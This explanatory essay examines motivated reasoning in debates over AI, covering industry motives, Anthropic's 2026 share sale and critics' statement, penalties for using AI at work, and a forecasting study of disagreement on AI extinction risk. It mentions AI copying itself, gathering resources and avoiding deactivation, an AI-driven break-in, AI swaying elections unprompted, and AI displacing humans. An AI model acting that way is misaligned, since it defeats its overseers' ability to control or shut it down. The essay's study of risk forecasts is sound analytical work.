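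Skeptics are also accused of motivated reasoning. deBoer was replying to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who had described several kinds of skepticism about AI as forms of denial. Alan Turing made a similar charge in 1950. He suspected that some people rejected the idea of thinking machines because they found the consequences too dreadful, and he expected this to be especially common among intellectuals, who value thinking most. In a lecture the following year, he predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

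### Checking the accusations

If these motives strongly affect beliefs about AI, people with different stakes should judge the same evidence differently. Few experiments seem to have tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and studies designed for other purposes.

If money were a major influence, people in industry should be noticeably more confident in AI and less afraid of it than academics. In Field's small survey, the two groups differed only slightly, and not consistently in that direction. LEAP's larger comparisons also found few differences between professions. But profession is a poor measure of financial interest, since a professor may own shares in an AI company and a programmer in industry may own none.

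Fear of losing their jobs should make people doubt that machines can do their own work, even while they believe machines can do other people's. Two surveys offer some evidence of this. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within 50 years, yet 80% of workers expected their own jobs to survive in their current form. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 about four occupations expected machines to replace truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons before AI researchers. But people also know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs, which could also explain these answers. To separate fear from knowledge, a researcher would have to compare people who know a job equally well but differ in how much they would lose.

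METR's 2025 trial allows a rough comparison between insiders and outsiders. Before it began, the programmers expected AI to save them less time than outside economists and machine-learning researchers forecast, as the job-threat explanation predicts. AI actually made the programmers slower, so their forecasts were the most accurate, and if anxiety lowered those forecasts, it reduced their error. Anxiety also does not easily explain why the programmers still overestimated how much AI had helped them after the trial.

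Kunda's explanation also implies that wishes should affect beliefs less as evidence becomes clearer. The response to the Riemann proof fits this, since hardly anyone who had doubted language models denied that the theorem was true, and people argued instead about what the proof meant for the future. But people who weigh evidence fairly would also agree more when it is clear, so this does little to show that motives affected people's views.

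A better test would adapt the caffeine experiment. Researchers could give programmers and nurses a report claiming that AI will soon do most programming, then tell half of each group that this would eliminate programmers' jobs and the other half that it would only change programmers' daily routine. If programmers found flaws in the report mainly when told their jobs were at risk, and nurses showed no such difference, fear would be a better explanation than expertise. Researchers could test financial interest the same way, by giving some participants a small stake in an AI company before they read the report.

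### Leaders who warn of the danger

Financial interest does not easily explain why leaders of AI companies warn about AI's dangers, because manufacturers usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did for decades. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and that he and three other Anthropic leaders signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

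Critics reply that warnings about AI's dangers help companies sell it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. But if the critics are right, a financial motive could explain why a chief executive would call AI either safe, to protect sales, or dangerous, to advertise its power. When the motive explains both statements equally well, neither is evidence for it.

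The motive can explain a narrower belief better than it explains fear of AI in general. In 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents in AI systems. Altman said in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Neither man's fear can have come from owning his present company, but each now has a motive to believe that the world is safer if *his* company builds the technology. Nobody can observe how things would have gone without Anthropic or OpenAI, so this belief is easy to justify for anyone who wants to hold it, though it may still be true.

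Anthropic's actions in 2026 made the question of motivated reasoning more pressing. According to an analysis by Fudan University (2026), the company published a report on June 4 warning that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and calling on leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion, and outside observers connected the filing to the report. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones.

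These events have two possible explanations. Anthropic may have warned sincerely and kept going because stopping alone would have let less careful rivals take the lead. Or it may have found a warning that required nothing of it until everyone else agreed to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with some bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, which would be surprising if it cared only about profit. He also calls some of its other actions deeply disappointing and considers its safety culture inadequate.

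### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that serve its own interests, and using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees. The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

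Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, warned against a company persuading itself that everyone benefits if it dominates, which is close to Kunda's idea. The statement offers little evidence about what Anthropic's leaders have convinced themselves of, and its stronger charges are about conduct. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's complaint that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anyone can check that by comparing the old and new policies, without knowing why the company changed them.

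The signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin helped found xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Hendrycks has advised xAI for a salary of one dollar and no shares, an arrangement meant to remove the financial motive.

No single motive is likely to explain why everyone on the list signed. The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants nobody to build superintelligence; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. When people with opposed interests accept the same charge, their interests are less likely to be the reason. But they may have signed for incompatible reasons, and most of them gave up very little by adding their names to a short statement.

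### People who gave up money to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo expected speaking out to cost him much more. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it. If they refused, its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose a stake he estimated at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

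Kokotajlo's choice is strong evidence that he meant what he said. A financial motive cannot explain it, because he expected it to cost him a fortune. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since people have made larger sacrifices for false beliefs. A reputation for sacrifice can also help someone who later campaigns about AI, although Kokotajlo could not have counted on that in advance.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Coxon worked at both companies, so his description of their priorities deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But his view of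 how dangerous superintelligence would be depends on arguments that outsiders can also examine.

The public hears from an unrepresentative group of AI company employees. Those who see nothing to worry about have little reason to resign with a warning, and some who are worried may have agreed to keep quiet. A forum post summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, included clauses against criticism, and that Anthropic withdrew them only after the outcry over OpenAI's. So neither a few dramatic resignations nor the silence of other employees can show what most employees think.

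A larger group signed an open letter in July 2026 that, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, called for controlling the pace of AI development. By July 28 it had 1,134 signatories from AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Many probably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. However, they risked far less by signing than they would have by resigning, and 267 signatories withheld their names. A slowdown that applied to everyone might also protect the companies already in the lead.

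### When a motive should change how much to trust someone

The main objection to all these accusations is that a motive does not make a belief false. In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis imagined a man who works out that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the man's arithmetic. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake. Lewis complained that people increasingly skipped this check, assumed that their opponent was wrong and went straight to explaining how he came to be wrong.

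People can also easily misjudge each other's motives. deBoer suspected that Mounk was angry at people who don't use AI because Mounk felt judged for having it do much of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting that Mounk does not use AI that way. The correction did not affect any of their disagreements about AI.

Every camp has motives that its opponents can point to, so counting motives doesn't show which camp is right. An investor may want AI to succeed, a translator may want it to fail, and someone who has warned about it for 20 years may want that effort to have been worthwhile. Kahan warned in Discover that people may see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

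Motives matter when a listener has to take someone's word, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new model can do a certain job, and the chief executive then announces that it can. If the executive would make this claim 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 27%. If an independent tester would make the same claim 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 8, and hearing it from the tester instead should raise the estimate from 20% to about 67%.

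An admission against the speaker's interest can be even stronger evidence. Suppose the executive would admit to a serious fault 30% of the time when the model had one, but only 2% of the time when it did not. The admission is then 15 times as likely if the fault exists, so a listener who had put the chance of a fault at 20% should raise it to about 79%. A general warning about AI is weaker evidence than such an admission if the warning may also attract investors. Knowing that a speaker has a motive helps, but the listener still has to judge what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

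A motive for making a claim matters far less once others can check the evidence. Anthropic had an enormous financial interest in the Riemann proof, which appeared the day after the company's shares began trading. That was a good reason to run the proof through independent checkers, but the company's interest no longer mattered once they accepted it. Anthropic has the same interest in its report that its staff merge eight times as much code as they used to. Outsiders can't inspect most of that code or judge how much of it was worth writing, so readers have good reason to discount the claim until someone independent can check it.

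## Status and professional identity

Some people could lose status, or standing in other people's eyes, because of AI even if they keep their jobs and savings. Colleagues who admire a programmer for solving hard problems may be less impressed once a machine solves the same problems in ten minutes. Worry about her status could make her play down AI in conversation while privately thinking well of it, or make her sincerely believe that AI is worse than it is. If status changes only what people say in front of their peers, it can't explain much of the spread of answers in anonymous surveys.

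In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire described photography as a refuge for painters too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies. He looked down on people who used cameras to make art, but he did not deny what a camera could do, and he was happy for scientists to use one when they needed exact records.

Skills don't always lose prestige when machines become better at them than people. Nobody has had a realistic chance against the best chess programs for about 20 years, yet grandmasters still have fans, because spectators want to watch people play. Programmers have less of this protection, since most customers never see the code and care only whether the software works.

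### How people judge colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, each described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell anyone about the tool.

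Their fears were reasonable. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a coworker or from no one. They rated the employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever their age, gender or occupation. In a 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, the same researchers explain that AI reduces the ability and effort a task requires, so observers infer that its users are less able and make less effort. That can't be the whole explanation, because a coworker's help also reduces the effort required, and people judged employees who had that help less harshly.

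The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick the daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared for digital work that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalized emails. Reif cautioned that participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text, and that the effect might be weaker among people who know each other.

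Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, tested programmers. They showed 1,026 engineers at a large technology company a piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written, either with or without AI. The code was the same every time. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that on an 11-point scale, the engineers gave the author's competence an average of 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, a drop of 9%. Researchers often express such a difference as an effect size:

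*d* = (average rating with AI − average rating without AI) ÷ standard deviation

Authors who used AI were rated 0.31 standard deviations lower on average (*d* = −0.31). The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. If someone drew one rating at random from each group, the author who used AI would have the higher rating about 41% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

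The engineers thought less of an author who used AI, but not of the code. Their average ratings of the work were 7.02 and 6.90, a difference that chance could easily explain. They lowered their ratings of the author by 0.83 points for women who used AI and 0.41 points for men. Gai told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that men faced no penalty, which does not fit these figures. Engineers who had not adopted AI lowered their ratings by 0.90 points on average, while those who had adopted it showed no significant change.

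One company installed its AI assistant on every work computer, but after a year only 41% of its engineers had tried it. In a survey of 919 of them, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager for using AI had adopted it, compared with 33% of those who expected a large penalty. But most of the engineers expected very little penalty. On a seven-point scale, women averaged 1.96 and men 1.75, so fear of looking incompetent probably explains only a small part of the low use.

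A newer experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), found little or no penalty for using AI. In it, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, each with a randomly assigned note stating that the author had or had not used AI. The note had a tiny effect on the author's perceived competence (*d* = −0.07), and the confidence interval ruled out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. The author's job title did bias the engineers' technical judgments. They rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed a junior colleague, rather than a senior one, had written it.

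Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, which may be why they didn't hold it against anyone. Experience may have taught them that using AI well takes skill. They may also have been reluctant to look down on something they did themselves, so their tolerance isn't necessarily more objective than other people's disapproval.

The note about AI was only one sentence, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer noticed it. If fewer than about 46% did, those who noticed could have given a penalty as large as the earlier one, and the average across all engineers would still fit the Microsoft data. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance, and most of them work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

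Professional pride can't be the only source of these penalties, because people outside a profession, who have no reputation in it to protect, impose them too. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictional family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did. Observers may also see AI use as a sign that someone doesn't care enough. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticized the use of AI for personal messages much more than its use for code or schedules.

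### What people do when others are watching

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) measured what people do to avoid such judgments. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would review their results, and the best workers could return for double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

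Workers who expected the specialist to see only their accuracy switched in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for workers whose switching was also visible. The second group was also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, although they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. Both groups had the same AI, and Almog assigned people to them at random, so the second group switched less because the specialist could see them do it, not because they had a lower opinion of the AI.

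They had some reason to. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another and paid them according to their eventual partner's accuracy. The raters still marked people down for relying on AI, treating three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. An evaluator might reasonably think that someone who earned the same score with less help was more skilled, but unaided skill mattered less here than it would have elsewhere because the next job came with the same AI.

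Many workers avoid the problem by hiding their use of AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that freelancers have a particular reason to do so, because their future work depends on clients' reviews.

Secrecy about AI use can mislead even unbiased colleagues. Suppose AI helps to write 100 documents in an office, of which 80 are good and 20 are poor. Most people who write the good ones don't mention AI, so colleagues learn of its role in only 16 of them. Colleagues detect AI in 18 of the poor ones because they recognize the kinds of mistakes it makes. More than half of the 34 documents they know involved AI are therefore poor, although the true share is one in five. People who hide their AI use to protect their reputations could in this way make their colleagues think less of AI.

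### Losing status without denying the evidence

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents despite his pride. In January 2026 he wrote that he was now mostly programming in English, "a bit sheepishly" telling a model what code to write. He admitted this "hurts the ego a bit", The Decoder reports, but he found the agents too useful to give up.

By then Karpathy also felt pressure in the other direction. *Karpathy* (2026), from Ramblings of Software Craftsman, reprints a post in which he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that failing to get the available boost from AI felt like a "skill issue". According to Fortune, he told an interviewer in March that he became "extremely nervous" when he was not at the forefront. Among people like him, a programmer who gets nothing from agents may look incompetent, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate their gains.

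Status could push people toward either view of AI, depending on whom they want to impress. This makes it easy to use status to explain any opinion after the fact. Someone who explains a person's view this way should first say which group that person wants to impress and what that group admires.

Karpathy may also have found the admission easier than most programmers would, because his reputation would survive if he stopped writing code himself.

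The volunteers of decomp.dev had less to fall back on. The site tracked projects to decompile video games, which means recreating their source code from the finished program. Volunteers did this to study old games, preserve them or run them on new machines, and a single game could take years. Luke Street, who ran the site as "encounter", gave each project a meter that rose toward 100% as its volunteers matched more of the original code, according to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*.

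On October 15, 2026, Street announced that the site was closing. In the statement that Koebler (2026) quotes in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, he wrote that AI could speed up the work significantly with good guidance and human review, but that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People had copied unfinished projects and used AI to complete them, sometimes against the wishes of those who had started them. Others had raced to release barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling.

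Street's main complaint was about the community and its purpose, and he did not say that he missed being admired. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that he wanted people to decompile games in order to understand them. Still, his progress meter had been a public record of effort. When every fraction of a percent took hours of skilled work, a high number told visitors something about the people behind it. Once anyone could raise the number by paying for an AI subscription, it no longer did. (The closure was only partial, since Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, reports that the site still tracks its existing projects.)

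Some reactions to the Riemann proof were similar. De Toffoli and Duede found the proof empty but did not doubt the theorem, and Alpöge readily gave Claude credit. The technologist Ben Werdmuller described this division in a comment that Willison reprinted in January 2026. He expected AI to split the industry between people who want to get software to users faster and people who find meaning in the engineering itself and are upset to lose it. People in the two groups can still agree about what AI can do.

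These cases show that people can lose status to a machine and still describe it accurately, but not how often they do. Someone who dismisses AI out of hurt pride is unlikely to say so and may not be aware of the motive.

### The rewards for prophecy and debunking

Public commentators have another kind of status to protect, their audience's attention. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Producers may prefer guests who tell a clear story to those who give a range of probabilities.

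In a 1983 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, students who read favorable and unfavorable book reviews judged the unfavorable reviewers to be more intelligent and competent, but less likable. If people judge commentators on technology the same way, someone who praises a new AI model may look naive beside someone who criticizes it, regardless of who is right.

Predictions of catastrophe and dismissals of AI can both attract an audience because both are confident. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bender and Hanna called theirs *The AI Con*. A book arguing that the chance of catastrophe is between 2% and 20% would be hard to sell. Most of these writers held their views for years before they had a large readership, so the audience probably did not create their opinions. More likely, readers and journalists choose people who already sound certain.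 This would make the public argument look more polarized than AI researchers' survey answers.

Having an audience can also make it harder to change one's mind. Some people have done so publicly despite at least some of that pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor gave up the name *AI Snake Oil* for the much duller *AI as Normal Technology*, and Kokotajlo published later dates after becoming famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title. Their willingness to revise in public is a reason to take them more seriously, though it doesn't show that their revised views are correct.

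### Whether the judges underrate AI

None of the experiments on AI users shows that the people who judge them underrate AI. Someone who thinks AI is very good could think less of a colleague for using it, because a colleague whose work was mostly done by AI deserves less of the credit. The engineers in the code-rating experiment seem to have reasoned partly in this way. Çıtak reports that they credited a man who had used AI with 40% of the contribution and a woman who had used it with 35%, which leaves most of the credit for the AI.

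In one study in *Me vs. the machine*, all participants read advice written by ChatGPT, but half believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the truth rated the same advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. They were not professional advisers defending their reputations, and their bias against AI's output may simply have come from expecting a chatbot's advice to be worse.

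To test whether status makes people underrate AI, researchers would have to vary people's status without changing what they know. They could teach volunteers to solve two unfamiliar kinds of logic puzzle, then divide the volunteers into small groups. A coin toss would choose one kind of puzzle for each group. The group would publicly rank its members on that kind and applaud the best, and nobody would see the scores on the other kind.

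Everyone would then watch an AI attempt a few puzzles of each kind and privately forecast how many of another 100 it would solve. The researchers would already know the answer and would pay people for accurate forecasts. The important comparison is between people who won applause for solving one kind of puzzle and people who were equally good at it but won none.

Suppose the AI solves 70 of the 100. If the people without applause guess 68 on average and the applauded people guess 55, status has lowered the applauded group's estimates by 13 points. If both groups give the same private forecasts, but the applauded people give lower ones in front of their group, status has changed only what they say publicly.

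An afternoon's applause matters much less than a 20-year career, so finding no difference would not show that working professionals are free of the bias. The researchers could next compare experienced programmers with managers who used to program. Both groups know how hard the work is, but the managers' status no longer depends on it. If the programmers predicted worse AI performance than the managers did on the same coding jobs, and the AI then did better than the programmers expected, that would be good evidence that status makes people underrate AI.

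## Why long debate has not brought the sides together

People may disagree about AI catastrophe because they have spent too little time with people on the other side. Several readers suspected this after the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued without converging. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

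The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a single main question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025. The researchers used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their views. They considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the sides misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about how the world works in general.

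### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 people who were concerned about the risk, mainly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, helped to find them. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

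Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics read essays arguing for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent to summarize each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Much of this change may not have come from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't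 separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. At the end of the debate, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote themselves. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for doubt and the difficulty of alignment as a reason for concern. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right, and that the skeptics' version of that list left this claim out.

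Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Three of the 11 concerned participants also said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

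### What a crux is worth

The organizers and participants next looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. They proposed about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely the event it described was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

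A valuable crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of a question to one person as:

value = P(C) × D(if C happens) + P(not C) × D(if C doesn't happen)

P(C) is the probability the person gives the event, and D measures how far the answer would move her estimate of catastrophe. If the answer moves her estimate from *p* to *q*, then:

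D = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They also divided each value by the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. This makes it easier to compare skeptics, whose estimates started near zero, with everyone else.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer would be about 2% as useful to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which would put the question among the concerned group's better cruxes. When the researchers picked each person's best question, the median value on this scale was about 5% for the concerned group and nearly 10% for the skeptics.

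To find questions that would bring opponents closer together, they compared each of the 11 skeptics with each of the 11 concerned participants, making 121 pairs. The best question, for 49 of the pairs, was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". One typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers:

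| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the calculation uses a compromise between their odds, which comes to 22.2%. The gap they should expect is then:

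0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The disagreement shrank by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.22 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. It shrank by 5.35% on that scale, and 5.35% of 22.7 points is about 1.2.

The reduction is small partly because people who reason consistently can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by her own probabilities of 31.5% and 68.5%, average 22.9%, her starting estimate. If she expected the answer to reassure her on balance, she should already have lowered her estimate. The calculation brings her closer to Blake only because it uses the compromise probability of an alarming finding, which is lower than her own.

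For the same reason, a skeptic who starts by putting the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that he will later put it at 1% or higher.

But the possible changes can be larger than the expected one. Yael's estimate will fall by 3.5 points if METR finds nothing and rise by 7.6 points if it finds the abilities. Blake's estimate would barely change in the second case, so the most alarming result would leave them further apart.

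Some popular subjects of debate turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from whether American economic growth averages 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government requires companies to test AI before deploying it. Participants also disagreed about what explosive growth would mean. Ten thought that a year of more than 15% global growth by 2070 would point to a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would point to a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was close, and others as a sign that people could control very powerful AI.

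### What would move the skeptics

The skeptics' estimates were low, but they named events that would raise those estimates. The table gives the median skeptic's answers, starting from a risk of about 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes two disasters of growing size, the second killing 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage | 0.25% | 1.3% |
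| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 1% | 1% |
| An AI heavily influences a democratic election without anyone telling it to | 0.3% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% |

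The last of these appears to have happened. The list included the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI's system has solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. The skeptics had thought such a solution twice as likely as the concerned group did. The mathematical results of 2026 astonished people, but both groups had said beforehand that a result of this kind would tell them little about the danger. The median concerned participant even gave a slightly lower risk with a solution (20%) than without one (23.75%).

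The Hugging Face break-in is closer to the evidence the skeptics wanted. The study counts hacking that an AI does on its own as power-seeking. But to meet the condition in the table, the developers would also have to try to disable or destroy the system after seeing that behavior. Building a better sandbox would not count. A break-in also does not show that a model can copy itself and keep running when people try to stop it.

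People may find it hard to agree on whether AI has met METR's three conditions. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found parts of the wording confusing, pointed out that the largest models need specialized hardware, and thought one reading of the conditions demanded work that would take a team of human engineers. The question stays open until the end of 2030. No AI has caused a disaster that killed anywhere near 100,000 people, although $10 billion of damage would also count.

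People's predictions about what would change their minds are useful evidence but not reliable, so even a clear answer might not change minds as they expected. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters, their median estimate of existential risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, so what had seemed a terrible sign became mildly reassuring. One of them answered 90% and another 6%. Concerned participants also often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet the political response to GPT-4 lowered some of those estimates.

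### Agreement about the long run

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%.

They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would develop more slowly than software. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop it by 2100 but not deploy it widely,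 compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The groups came much closer when the study asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. A bad outcome now meant that AI, or people using it, caused human extinction, cut the population by more than half, or left the typical person's well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
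| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The last row implies that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the skeptics a 30% chance. The groups agree less than these figures suggest, because the category includes both extinction and a crowded but miserable world. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% for the period before 2100 came from outcomes in which humanity survives. The median estimate of the chance that an AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast events centuries ahead.

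The groups may still be closer on policy than on their risk estimates. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

### Slow change and the fate of other species

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. To them, the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside much more capable machines.

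The starting point of a calculation can reverse its result. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained that skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and then multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group tends to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose a list has five independent events, each with a 50% chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% if all five must go wrong to cause it, but about 97% if all five must go right to prevent it. Each side becomes more confident as it adds more steps to its list.

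Neither calculation can show which list is right. That depends on what would happen by default, which the sides disagree about and which the skeptics left out when they summarized their opponents' case.
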